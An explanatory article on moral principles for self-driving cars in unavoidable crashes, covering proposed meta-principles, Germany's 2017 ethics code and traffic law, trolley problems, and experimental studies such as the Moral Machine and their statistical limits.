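# Shared moral principles for self-driving cars: what experiments, theories and codes agree on

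## What is a shared moral principle for a self-driving car?

An autonomous vehicle (AV), or self-driving car, is driven by a system of sensors and software that perceives the road and selects the vehicle's path. Engineers build these systems to avoid crashes, but some crashes will still happen, and in a few of them every available path will harm someone. The choice of path then determines who is harmed, and the people who built the software shaped that choice long before the crash. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and lawyers have therefore looked for shared moral principles for AVs, meaning general moral rules for such cases that people of different cultures and ethical views could accept.

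*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example. A car is too close to a zebra crossing to stop for the two pedestrians on it. It will hit them unless it swerves, which would endanger its own two passengers. There is no agreed answer about what the car should do. The passengers might reasonably want it to protect them, and the pedestrians might answer that they were crossing where the law lets them cross.

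A designer cannot leave this question open, as a philosophy seminar can, because the car will either hit the pedestrians or swerve even if its code doesn't address the choice. A system that only brakes in its lane will hit the pedestrians, and so will one instructed to protect its occupants first. A system that minimises expected injury may swerve.

To test software, testers need an oracle, a standard for deciding which outputs count as failures. For ordinary driving, the oracle is easy to state. The car should avoid collisions, obey traffic law and reach its destination. Nobody has an oracle for the zebra crossing, and Tang and colleagues conclude that moral testing is nearly impossible without universal moral principles.

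Approval authorities already have legal duties in this area. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the German Road Traffic Act, has since 2021 required every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. Where every option endangers human life, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle complies before the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit. The European Union type-approval rules of 2022 contain the same ban on weighting and add that a car must not rank people outside it below the people inside. The second rule excludes a car that always saves its passengers at the zebra crossing. An official must still decide whether to accept a car that always swerves, or one that chooses the option with the lower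 expected injury.

### The four meta-principles

Tang and colleagues respond by looking for rules general enough to survive the disagreement. They call these moral meta-principles and define them as "widely recognized, common-sense moral rules" that should keep the decisions of a driving system in line with fundamental human values. They propose four:

1. A driving system should treat different individuals equitably, whatever their age, gender or physical or mental condition.
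2. It should protect human life before the life of other animals.
3. It should tend to keep the total number of casualties as low as possible.
4. It should take traffic conditions into account, in particular whether the people at risk are obeying the traffic rules, and protect those who are.

They name four sources for the list. One is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of decisions about imaginary AV crashes from people in 233 countries and territories. Another is the German ethics code in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) from BMVI, then the German transport ministry. The other two come from psychology: Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which maps the broad values that people hold in all cultures, and moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to a few recurring concerns such as care and fairness. None of the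 four principles rests specifically on Schwartz's theory, and the principle about traffic rules rests on a survey by Liu and colleagues that is not among the four sources.

On a strict reading, the four principles do not settle the paper's own zebra crossing example. No animal is present. There are two people on each side, so the casualty principle does not separate the paths unless people are more likely to survive one of them. Nobody's age or gender is specified. The pedestrians are obeying the traffic rules, but the passengers have not broken any either.

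This is less damaging than it sounds if one reads each principle with an all-else-equal clause, so that it decides a case only when the options are alike in every other relevant way. That reading goes beyond the paper. Tang and colleagues hold other attributes constant when they test for equal treatment and for casualties, but they attach no such condition to the principles about animals and traffic rules. If two pedestrians are in one lane and one is in the other, all crossing lawfully, the casualty principle clearly favours sparing the pair. If the pair are crossing on red and the single pedestrian on green, all else is no longer equal, because the number of lives favours the pair but the traffic-rule principle favours the single pedestrian. Tang and colleagues do not say how to rank the principles in such conflicts.

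### Three ethical theories

Three families of ethical theory recur in the debate, and each directs attention to different facts about the zebra crossing.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected. A utilitarian compares the expected deaths and injuries on each path, and would probably have the car swerve if seat belts and airbags give the passengers better odds than the pedestrians.

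Deontology is the view that duties and rights limit what anyone may do, even to achieve a better overall outcome. A deontologist asks who has a right to be where they are, who brought the danger onto the road, and whether redirecting the harm to the passengers would wrong them.

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that no one could reasonably reject. For self-driving cars, a contractualist looks for a general crash rule that both passengers and pedestrians could accept, and tests it against the strongest objection any one of them could raise.

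### The trolley problem

Most experiments on self-driving car dilemmas derive from a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot. In a 1967 article on abortion, she described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. Most people accept that the driver may steer towards the one man, and hardly anyone accepts the execution, though in both cases one person would die instead of five. Foot explained this by arguing that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to help. The driver will kill someone on either track, so he faces two duties not to harm and may break the smaller one. The judge would break a duty not to harm to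 fulfil a duty to help.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976 and made it harder. In her switch version, a bystander who so far threatens nobody can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people towards one. Most people think the bystander may pull it, even though Foot's rule forbids killing one person to help five. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong. The problem is to explain why people judge the two cases differently when both involve killing one person to save five.

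Foot and Thomson largely took the verdicts for granted and looked for the principle behind them. Later experimenters used such scenarios to find out what the verdicts are, sometimes also hoping to learn what a car should do. Hölzer, of Hamburg University of Technology, observes that the literature on AVs still concentrates on crashes in which the vehicle must distribute unavoidable harm, and that authors often call these trolley cases. The zebra crossing case differs from a trolley case in an important way, because one of the two groups at risk is inside the vehicle.

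### Choosing, judging, principles and what ought to be done

The trolley literature also shows how easily four different things run together.

People's choices are the simplest to record. In many surveys, about 90 percent of respondents choose to divert the trolley. In 2017, the YouTuber Michael Stevens put seven people, one at a time, at what they believed was a real railway switch with a train approaching, and five left the lever alone. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that survey answers may not predict what people would do.

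What people judge to be right can differ from both. A passenger might choose to save herself and admit that she had no right to. Many experiments also use a forced choice, a question that allows only "save A" or "save B". Someone who thinks the car should treat A and B alike still has to pick one, so the data contain a preference that isn't the person's moral view.

A principle is more general than a judgment about one case. People who would spare two pedestrians rather than one in a particular picture have not necessarily accepted a rule that also covers footbridges, passengers and jaywalkers. Even a principle that everyone accepts may not settle what the car should do in a given crash, because it can conflict with another principle, the law or the limits of what the sensors can detect.

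Tang and colleagues move across several of these distinctions when they argue for their fourth principle. In a survey, a large majority chose to protect the pedestrian who was crossing lawfully. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of social consensus and conclude that driving systems should give priority to law-abiding people. Their conclusion may well be correct, but it needs the further premise that a majority's choices in hypothetical cases are a good reason to decide real ones the same way.

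### The German ethics code of 2017

A German commission made the best-known official attempt to state such principles. The transport minister appointed fourteen members under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included professors of law, philosophy, business ethics and computing, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, an auxiliary bishop, and the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation. They first met on 30 September 2016, held five plenary meetings, heard outside experts and took test drives. According to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), the minister and Di Fabio presented the final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017.

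The BMVI report contains twenty rules. Most cover safety, liability, data and the handover between driver and machine, and three concern unavoidable harm.

The Commission's rule 7 gives the protection of human life top priority among legally protected interests. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must program systems to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The members knew that following the rule could sometimes cause serious harm, since property damage can include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. They adopted it anyway because they preferred a plausible, feasible rule that reduces harm in most cases to a perfect one that nobody can yet implement.

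Rule 8 covers true dilemmas, where the decision is between one human life and another. The Commission holds that such decisions depend on the actual situation, and that no one can standardise them or program them so that they are "ethically unquestionable". Its reason comes from criminal law. A human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not culpable. The court makes that judgement after the event, about one person under pressure, and it cannot be turned into an instruction written in advance for every car.

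In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the rule, those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not.

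The middle two parts are in tension, and the Commission's commentary in BMVI presents arguments on both sides. The first comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, the law on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because that would treat them as mere instruments. The second is that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. If a rule that minimises casualties lowers every road user's risk equally, then it was in the interest even of the people it later harms, much as compulsory vaccination is in everyone's interest although it will injure a few. A contractualist would recognise this reasoning. The Commission nevertheless refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It added that saving as many people as possible seems reasonable where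 several lives are already under imminent threat, but acknowledged that its members had not reached full consensus and that the question needed further study. The report contains no test for when a life counts as already threatened. Many dilemmas depend on that test, since a pedestrian in the other lane is safe until the car swerves.

The last part of rule 9 applies to the zebra crossing. Passengers help create the risk and pedestrians, on the natural reading, do not, so the car should not run down the pedestrians to save the passengers. But the Commission also declined to require a car's user to give up his own life. It gives the example of a hillside road where children are playing and the car can avoid them only by going over a cliff. A driver at the wheel could choose whether to accept his own death. If a programmer has decided in advance, even correctly, the driver loses that choice,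 and the Commission regarded this loss of self-determination as a serious objection.

The code was not legally binding. On 23 August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to implement it (Bird & Bird, *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, 2017). When parliament added rules for autonomous vehicles to the Road Traffic Act in 2021, it included a section with the code's priority for human life and its ban on weighting by personal characteristics. The section omits the ban on offsetting victims and gives no instruction about numbers.

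The code firmly supports two of the four meta-principles, equal treatment and putting people before animals. It supports minimising casualties only with qualifications, and the commission's own members disagreed about it. Rules 7 to 9 contain nothing about whether the people at risk are obeying the traffic rules.

### Three senses of "widely shared"

Much depends on what "widely recognised" means, and there are at least three things it could mean.

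A principle is shared in direction if most people in every country or group favor the same choice. It is shared in strength if those majorities are also equally large. In the trolley problem, about 90 percent of survey respondents would divert the trolley. Among the professional philosophers whom David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed in 2009, 68 percent would divert it, 8 percent would not, and the rest held another view or could not answer. The groups agree in direction but not in strength, though part of the gap probably comes from letting the philosophers decline both options.

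When two principles conflict, the strength of people's preference for each determines what they want the car to do. Suppose that people in two countries all prefer to save more lives and to protect those who obey the traffic rules. A car must hit either three pedestrians crossing on red or one crossing on green. If people in the first country give more weight to the number of lives and people in the second give more weight to obeying the rules, the first group will want the car to spare the three and the second will want it to spare the one, even though they agree on the direction of both principles.

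In the remaining sense, a principle is shared among theories rather than populations if utilitarians, deontologists and contractualists can each endorse it for their own reasons. For example, Foot held that a tram driver may steer towards one person instead of five because of how his duties compare, and a utilitarian would tell him to do so because four more people live. The two approaches disagree about the footbridge case. The public can also agree where theories do not, as with the number of people saved. Large majorities of survey respondents would have the car save the larger group, but fourteen German experts with nine months to discuss the question could not agree on when it may do so.

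## How do experiments measure what people want a car to do?

Much of the evidence on public preferences comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that is one of Tang and colleagues' four sources. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the website in June 2016. Visitors look at drawings of unavoidable crashes and click on the outcome they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions in *The Moral Machine experiment*. More than 2.3 million people took part, making an average of about 17 decisions each.

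The team used a public website because it wanted to cover so many scenarios. An ordinary survey can measure whether people would save five rather than one, or a child rather than a pensioner. But combining a dozen such preferences produces millions of possible crashes, and comparing countries requires many more respondents still.

### A session on the Moral Machine

A session has 13 dilemmas. In each, the car can stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill the other instead. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that includes babies, executives, homeless people, dogs and cats. The user can answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" only by clicking on one of two pictures, which show the two outcomes.

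The dilemmas vary nine factors. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas focus on six of these factors, with two dilemmas each for gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and number of characters. The software randomises the other three factors in all twelve: which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It draws these twelve dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities. The remaining dilemma is entirely random.

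In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A user who keeps the car on course might want to protect the young, the passengers or the law-abiding, or might dislike swerving, and nobody could tell which from a single answer. Researchers therefore use conjoint analysis, a statistical method that infers the weight of each feature from many choices between options that differ in several features at once. The software mixes the features at random, so young characters are sometimes in the car and sometimes on the road, sometimes crossing on green and sometimes on red. Over millions of choices, researchers can separate the effect of age from the effects of the other features.

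At the end of a session, users see whom they spared most and how their priorities compare with other people's, and they can share this summary with friends. From October 2016 they could also fill in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. The analysis of individual differences uses the 492,921 people who completed it, roughly a fifth of all users.

### The average marginal component effect

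For each factor, Awad and colleagues estimated an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the difference that one feature makes to the probability that users spare a character, averaged over all the other features. For age, the formula is:

AMCE (age) = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

The result is +1 if users always spare the young, −1 if they always spare the elderly, and 0 if age makes no difference on average.

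In an invented example of the calculation, four people each answer two dilemmas. Both dilemmas set one young pedestrian against one elderly pedestrian and differ only in who has the green light.

| Respondent | Young person on green | Elderly person on green |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | spares young | spares young |
| Ben | spares young | spares young |
| Carla | spares young | spares elderly |
| David | spares young | spares elderly |

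The young person survives in six of the eight choices, a probability of 0.75, and the elderly person in two, a probability of 0.25. The AMCE for age is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The AMCE for lawfulness, calculated from the same choices, is also 0.50, because the person with the green light survives in all four choices in the left column and two of the four in the right, also six of eight.

Only Ana and Ben chose by age. Carla and David spared whoever had the green light. If instead three people always spared the young person and one always spared the elderly person, the young would again survive in six of eight choices. The AMCE for age would still be 0.50, but the AMCE for lawfulness would drop to zero.

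The average also depends on which dilemmas the researchers ask about. In the table, the age effect is 1 when the young person has the green light and 0 when the elderly person does. It averages 0.50 because each situation comes up equally often. If the young person had the green light in three-quarters of the dilemmas, the same four people would produce an AMCE of 0.75.

In the Moral Machine data, the AMCE for age is 0.49 in favour of the young. Each age dilemma sets a young group against an elderly one, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1. An effect of 0.49 therefore means that users spared the young in about 74.5 percent of choices and the elderly in 25.5 percent. These figures are based on choices, so neither 49 percent nor 74.5 percent is the share of people who think a car should prefer the young. The effect also does not measure how strongly people feel. Because every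 dilemma forces a choice, the average includes choices by people who think age should make no difference.

### The global ranking

Awad and colleagues plot the nine effects as bars and state the figure for age. The table below shows how they describe the sizes of the other effects, in the order in which Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues summarise the results in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019).

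| Users tended to spare | rather than | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| humans | pets | among the three strongest |
| more characters | fewer characters | among the three strongest |
| the young | the elderly | 0.49, among the three strongest |
| people crossing legally | people crossing illegally | moderate |
| people of higher status | people of lower status | weaker but clear |
| the fit | the less fit | weaker but clear |
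| women | men | weak |
| pedestrians | passengers | weak |
| those who survive if the car stays on course | those who survive if it swerves | very weak |

Awad and colleagues call the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers should consider. They regard the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course as too weak to matter much for policy.

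The ranking depends partly on the experiment's design. The effect of group size varies with whether the larger group has one extra member or four, and the headline figure averages over these cases. A survey that only compared one person with two could produce a different ranking of group size and age from the same respondents.

A separate analysis compares single characters with an ordinary adult. Users were most likely to spare the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult man or woman. This difference is much smaller than 0.49, mainly because the girl is compared with an ordinary adult rather than an elderly person.

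Among the people who completed the survey, personal background made little difference. None of the six characteristics changed any effect by as much as 0.1. Men favoured female characters less than women did, by about 0.06, and more religious respondents put somewhat more weight on humans over pets. No characteristic, including gender and income, reversed the direction of a preference on any of the nine factors. Preferences differed more between countries, mostly in strength.

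### Who answered, and what they knew

The sample was self-selected, since people came because the site had gone viral. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, but this measures only random error, which is small because there were so many answers. It would be just as small if every respondent were a student interested in technology.

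Awad and colleagues defend the Moral Machine data by pointing out that the differences between countries match cultural groupings found in earlier research, which would be unlikely if the answers were noise. They also argue that their users resemble the connected, technology-minded people who will probably adopt AVs first. But pedestrians who never buy an AV will share the road with them, and the Moral Machine is a weaker guide to what those pedestrians want.

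Participation was also very uneven. The 130 countries with enough respondents for a comparison had between 101 and 448,125 each, so a few countries can dominate a pooled average. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) uses the nine human effects as a benchmark for 75 language model configurations, but notes that the data come mostly from Western participants and should not count as a universal moral standard.

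The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty about who will die and about whether the car has correctly identified someone as a child, a doctor or a criminal. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. In a real version of the zebra crossing case, for instance, the passengers might well survive a swerve. The Moral Machine didn't include such odds, so its results don't measure how much risk to passengers people would accept to save a pedestrian.

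### Other ways of asking

In a policy question, people state a general rule instead of choosing between two pictures. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions*, let Americans answer that a car should ignore personal features, and most did so for gender, fitness and status. The Moral Machine offered a similar option on an extra page. Users could move a slider for each of the nine factors, or leave it in the middle to treat both sides alike, according to *How morally egalitarian are we?* in the science magazine Cosmos.

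Researchers can also ask people to rate how acceptable each action is. Unlike a forced choice, this lets respondents rate both actions as acceptable or both as wrong. But similar ratings don't help a programmer choose between the actions.

People's choices do not always match their own ratings. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), volunteers in Denmark judged six classic dilemmas in writing about a week before a laboratory experiment with pictures of self-driving car crashes. Those who were readier to approve of sacrifices like the one in the footbridge case were slightly more likely to let the car hit the pedestrian. Judgements of cases like the trolley switch, which looks much more like steering a car, did not predict their choices.

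Sütfeld and colleagues tested whether people answer differently when virtual reality puts them in the driver's seat. In their first study, 43 people wore a headset and had about four seconds to decide, while 42 sat at an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw the dilemmas both as a realistic street and as plain text. In each dilemma, the car was heading towards two obstacles in separate lanes, and the participant chose which to spare. The obstacles were usually people of different ages or genders, or an animal.

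The answers were broadly similar. Across the conditions of this study and a second one with 93 people, participants saved children in about 90 percent of cases and the elderly in about 10 percent. In the second study, participants saved elderly people more often in the realistic street than in the text. The word "elderly" may make age stand out more than a figure on the road does, although some participants also said they found it hard to tell elderly figures from other adults.

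When participants had only 1.2 or 1.6 seconds to choose, they showed a weaker preference for the young and a weaker aversion to sparing the elderly. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people had misread the figures or had no time to weigh the choice.

They conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing in traffic dilemmas, although earlier researchers found large gaps between the two in classic dilemmas. This supports using cheap online surveys, but the evidence is limited. The participants were mostly students in Germany, and the comparison between headset and screen was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in the effect of age. Both methods also forced participants to choose between two victims, so their agreement doesn't show whether people would have preferred to treat the victims alike.

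### Passenger or pedestrian, fast or slow

Moral Machine users decide what the car should do without being told to imagine themselves as anyone in the picture. Frank and colleagues tested whether imagining a role changes people's decisions, using more than 12,000 decisions from six online studies and the laboratory experiment in Denmark. In most of the studies, they asked people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and gave them either a few seconds or much longer to decide.

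The simplest dilemma had one passenger and one pedestrian. Participants in the United States chose to sacrifice the pedestrian in 36.5 percent of cases when they had 30 seconds to decide, and in 21.5 percent when they had five. People who imagined being the pedestrian made this choice in 22.8 percent of cases, and those who imagined being the passenger made it in 32.4 percent. Taking the passenger's perspective raised the figure by about ten points, but both groups spared the pedestrian in most cases.

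The figures for time pressure need some caution. The survey software let people overrun the limit, so Frank and colleagues dropped anyone in the fast group who took more than seven seconds and anyone in the slow group who answered sooner. This removed 198 of 807 participants. Because it took hesitant people out of the fast group and quick deciders out of the slow group, the remaining groups may have differed in temperament as well as in the time they had.

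The laboratory experiment avoided this problem because the computer rejected late answers and the researchers excluded nobody. Each of the 128 participants made 84 decisions, one for each of 28 dilemmas from all three perspectives. The dilemmas had up to four people on each side.

| Participant imagines being | Pedestrians sacrificed, up to 60 seconds | Pedestrians sacrificed, under 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
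| the pedestrian | 43.1% | 32.1% |
| an observer | 49.6% | 38.8% |
| the passenger | 57.9% | 54.9% |

Time pressure had a smaller effect here, multiplying the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 0.71 after adjustment for other factors, compared with 0.44 in the first online study. Perspective mattered more, and this time it changed which choice the majority made. Most participants saved the group they imagined being in, whether passengers or pedestrians.

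Frank and colleagues explain the effect of time with dual-process theory, in which quick judgements follow simple moral rules and slower ones weigh consequences. They think people in a hurry apply a deontological rule against harming an innocent pedestrian, and people with time to think become more utilitarian. Some of their evidence fits this explanation. With two passengers in the car and one pedestrian on the road, participants who imagined being the pedestrian sacrificed that pedestrian in 4.3 percent of quick decisions and 60 percent of slow ones, although each of these groups was small. But time also mattered with one person on each side, where utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer either. Sütfeld and colleagues found no clear difference between a four-second limit and no limit. Their participants chose between two obstacles on the road, so perhaps time pressure matters most when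 the choice is between the car's occupants and someone outside.

Details of the pictures also affected people's choices. In one online study, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back roughly doubled the odds that people would sacrifice the pedestrian instead. The car drove itself in both versions, but people seem to have held the person in the usual driver's seat more responsible. In another study, a pedestrian crossing at a red light was less likely to be sacrificed than one crossing normally, the opposite of what Frank and colleagues expected. They suspected that participants had thought the red light was for the car. When they redrew the picture for the laboratory experiment, with a green light for the car and red lights for pedestrians, jaywalking multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.63, so the ambiguous light had apparently reversed the earlier result.

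### Do people give the same answer twice?

All of these studies assume that a person's answer reflects something lasting about them. The Moral Machine could not test this because it had some 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user would almost never see the same one twice.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when a moral choice is repeated, though with kidneys rather than cars. They asked people in an online panel which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make them harder to recognise. A participant's stability on a pair was the percentage of answers in which they chose the patient they picked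 most often. Someone who picked the same patient in eight answers out of ten scored 80 percent.

Stability was about 99 percent on easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 percent on the three contested pairs in the larger study. Only five of the 52 participants in the analysis were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness does not explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when their other answers indicated that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal.

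Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, and compared the models' predicted choices for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4 percent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since models trained on answers generated by a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6 percent of pairs.

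The samples were small and American, and people's answers may be more consistent about cars than about kidneys. But the result is in line with earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that 8 to 20 percent of participants switched sides when they faced the same trolley-style dilemma a second time.

In a large survey, random changes of mind in opposite directions partly cancel out, but they still shrink the measured effect. Suppose 80 percent of people really prefer to spare the larger group, but everyone gives the opposite answer 15 percent of the time. The survey will record a share of 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, and the AMCE will be 0.42 instead of 0.60. In general, a random error rate of *e* multiplies the true effect by 1 − 2*e*, so the measured effect keeps the correct direction as long as *e* is below one half.

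The survey may also rank preferences in the wrong order, because people make more errors on some questions than on others. If a second preference has a true effect of 0.50 but people get it wrong only 2 percent of the time, the survey will record 0.48 and rank it above the first, whose true effect is larger. Errors also cancel out only if they are independent. If a misleading traffic light biases everyone in the same direction, collecting more answers will not correct the bias.

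The kidney studies suggest that people's answers are stable when they see a large difference between the options. A principle such as "save more lives", if it applies only when all else is equal, covers cases of this kind. Ranking two principles is harder. To find out how many extra lives outweigh a red-light violation, researchers have to ask about cases where the two considerations nearly balance, and people are most likely to change their answers in those cases. Asking fewer, better-chosen questions does not avoid this difficulty. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines methods that select informative questions for each person, and concludes that their success depends partly on how much that person's answers vary. Boerstler and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat hard questions with the same people on different days before anyone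 bases an important policy on the answers.

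## Should people come before animals, and more lives before fewer?

Two of the four meta-principles, putting people before animals and minimising casualties, match two of the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. The main ethical theories agree on putting a person before an animal, but philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the number of lives should count at all.

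### People before animals

Suppose a dog runs in front of a car that is too close to stop. The car can hit the dog, or swerve and hit a cyclist. Utilitarians, deontologists and contractualists would all have it hit the dog, but for different reasons.

A utilitarian counts the dog's pain and the years of life it would lose, but still puts the cyclist first. A person normally loses more by dying, including plans and relationships that span decades, and leaves more grief behind. Because this judgment depends on comparing the losses, a large enough number of dogs could reverse it.

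Deontologists look at the status and rights of those at risk. Immanuel Kant held that people have a dignity that nothing else can equal because they can reason about how to act, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people crueller to each other. The American philosopher Tom Regan rejected this view of animals and argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that many of them have rights of their own. But when he imagined an overloaded lifeboat with four people and a dog, he concluded that the dog should be thrown overboard because death would harm any of the people more, and that the same would be true if saving the people meant sacrificing a million dogs.

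For a contractualist, the cyclist has a very strong objection to any rule that lets a car kill her to spare a dog. The dog cannot object, but T. M. Scanlon, who gave contractualism its best-known modern form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), considers whether a trustee might object on an animal's behalf. Even if a trustee could, the objection would be weaker than the cyclist's, because the dog has less to lose.

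The best-known objection to ranking species comes from Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that species is no more a moral reason in itself than race or sex, and that equal pain matters equally whoever feels it. He uses the term "speciesism" for favoring one's own species simply because it is one's own. The objection applies directly to the meta-principle, which mentions only species.

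Singer's argument doesn't change the verdict about the cyclist. He also holds that it is generally worse to kill a being that is aware of its own future and has plans for it, and the cyclist has far more of this awareness than the dog. His view differs from the principle when a human lacks these capacities, as a newborn baby does. But a car cannot measure anyone's mental capacities, and a system that tried to would break the principle of equal treatment and the German ban on distinguishing people by mental constitution. Someone who accepts Singer's argument could therefore still support the rule for cars on practical grounds, and not as a claim about what makes a life valuable.

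The principle leaves open how much risk to a person a car may take to spare an animal. Suppose a fox runs into the road. Braking hard would save it, but there is a small probability *p* that the driver behind would crash and die. If the person's death is *v* times as bad as the fox's, a utilitarian would brake only when *p* × *v* is less than 1. With *p* at one in 10,000, a utilitarian who sets *v* at 1,000 would have the car brake, while one who sets it at 100,000 would have it hit the fox, even though both put humans first.

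The Moral Machine's dilemmas involve certain death, so every value of *v* above 1 leads to the same choice between one person and one animal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these values. Few people live by an absolute rule against taking any risk for an animal, which would avoid the question. They accept a tiny risk of killing someone whenever they drive to a shop. Germany's rule 7 gives priority to preventing injury to people but doesn't state how likely the injury must be.

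The only animals in the Moral Machine were dogs and cats, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in one group of countries. Hitting a large animal, such as a moose or a cow, can kill the people in the car, so the interests of people and animals often coincide in those cases.

### Approving of a car and buying one

Researchers have tested the principle of minimising casualties most directly in cases where the person who must die is the car's own passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online studies with 1,928 people in the United States.

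In the first study, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median rating of how a car should be programmed was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). In the second study, the number of pedestrians ranged from one to 100. Only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians and was strong when there were at least five.

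In the third study, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative in the car, their average rating of the sacrifice stayed above the midpoint of the scale. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each car, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even by killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

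The fourth study found the same gap with a different method. People divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that killed the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use by others, but only 33 for purchase.

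Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would benefit if all followed a rule but each person is tempted to break it. Governments often respond by making the rule compulsory, as some do with childhood vaccination. The last two studies tested whether people would accept such regulation for self-driving cars. In the fifth, participants again rated the sacrifice as highly moral, with a median of 70, but average support for enforcing it by law stayed below the midpoint even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, participants' median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the spread of safer cars.

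The gap between approving and buying is not evidence that people reject the principle, since someone can sincerely think a rule is fair and still hope it never applies to them. The low support for a law is more of a problem for anyone who wants to turn the principle into regulation, because participants answered that question as citizens rather than customers.

The studies are weaker as a forecast of sales. The participants earned 25 cents each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and do not represent the American population. Nobody spent money on a car. The purchase questions focused on one terrible and very rare event, while a real buyer would also consider price, convenience and the car's overall safety. Bonnefon and colleagues note that they measured attitudes at the very start of a public debate and that these may change.

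### Sacrificing oneself

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 people drive a virtual car while wearing a headset. The participants, mostly young and recruited in the German city of Osnabrück, drove at 36 km/h through fog, which left them four seconds to choose a lane. When one adult stood in one lane and a group in the other, nearly everyone hit the single person. Only seven participants hit the group when it had two or six members, and 12 when it had four.

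In another part of the experiment, the free lane ended at a cliff, so participants could save the group of two to seven people ahead only by driving over the edge. Faulhaber and colleagues found that the choices best fitted a model in which behaviour changed between four and five people, with participants consistently sacrificing themselves for groups of five or more. They report that about half were willing to die for one person, although the smallest group had two.

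Participants risked nothing by driving over a virtual cliff, and some said they thought the car was too slow to kill anyone. One of them had driven into the group expecting to injure people but not kill them. Fifteen of the original 216 participants did not finish, because of nausea or because they disagreed with the experiment, and the results leave out anyone who refused to make such choices. The evidence also does not justify the word "utilitarian" in the paper's title, because a person can choose to spare the larger group without being a utilitarian, as Foot did in the case of the tram driver.

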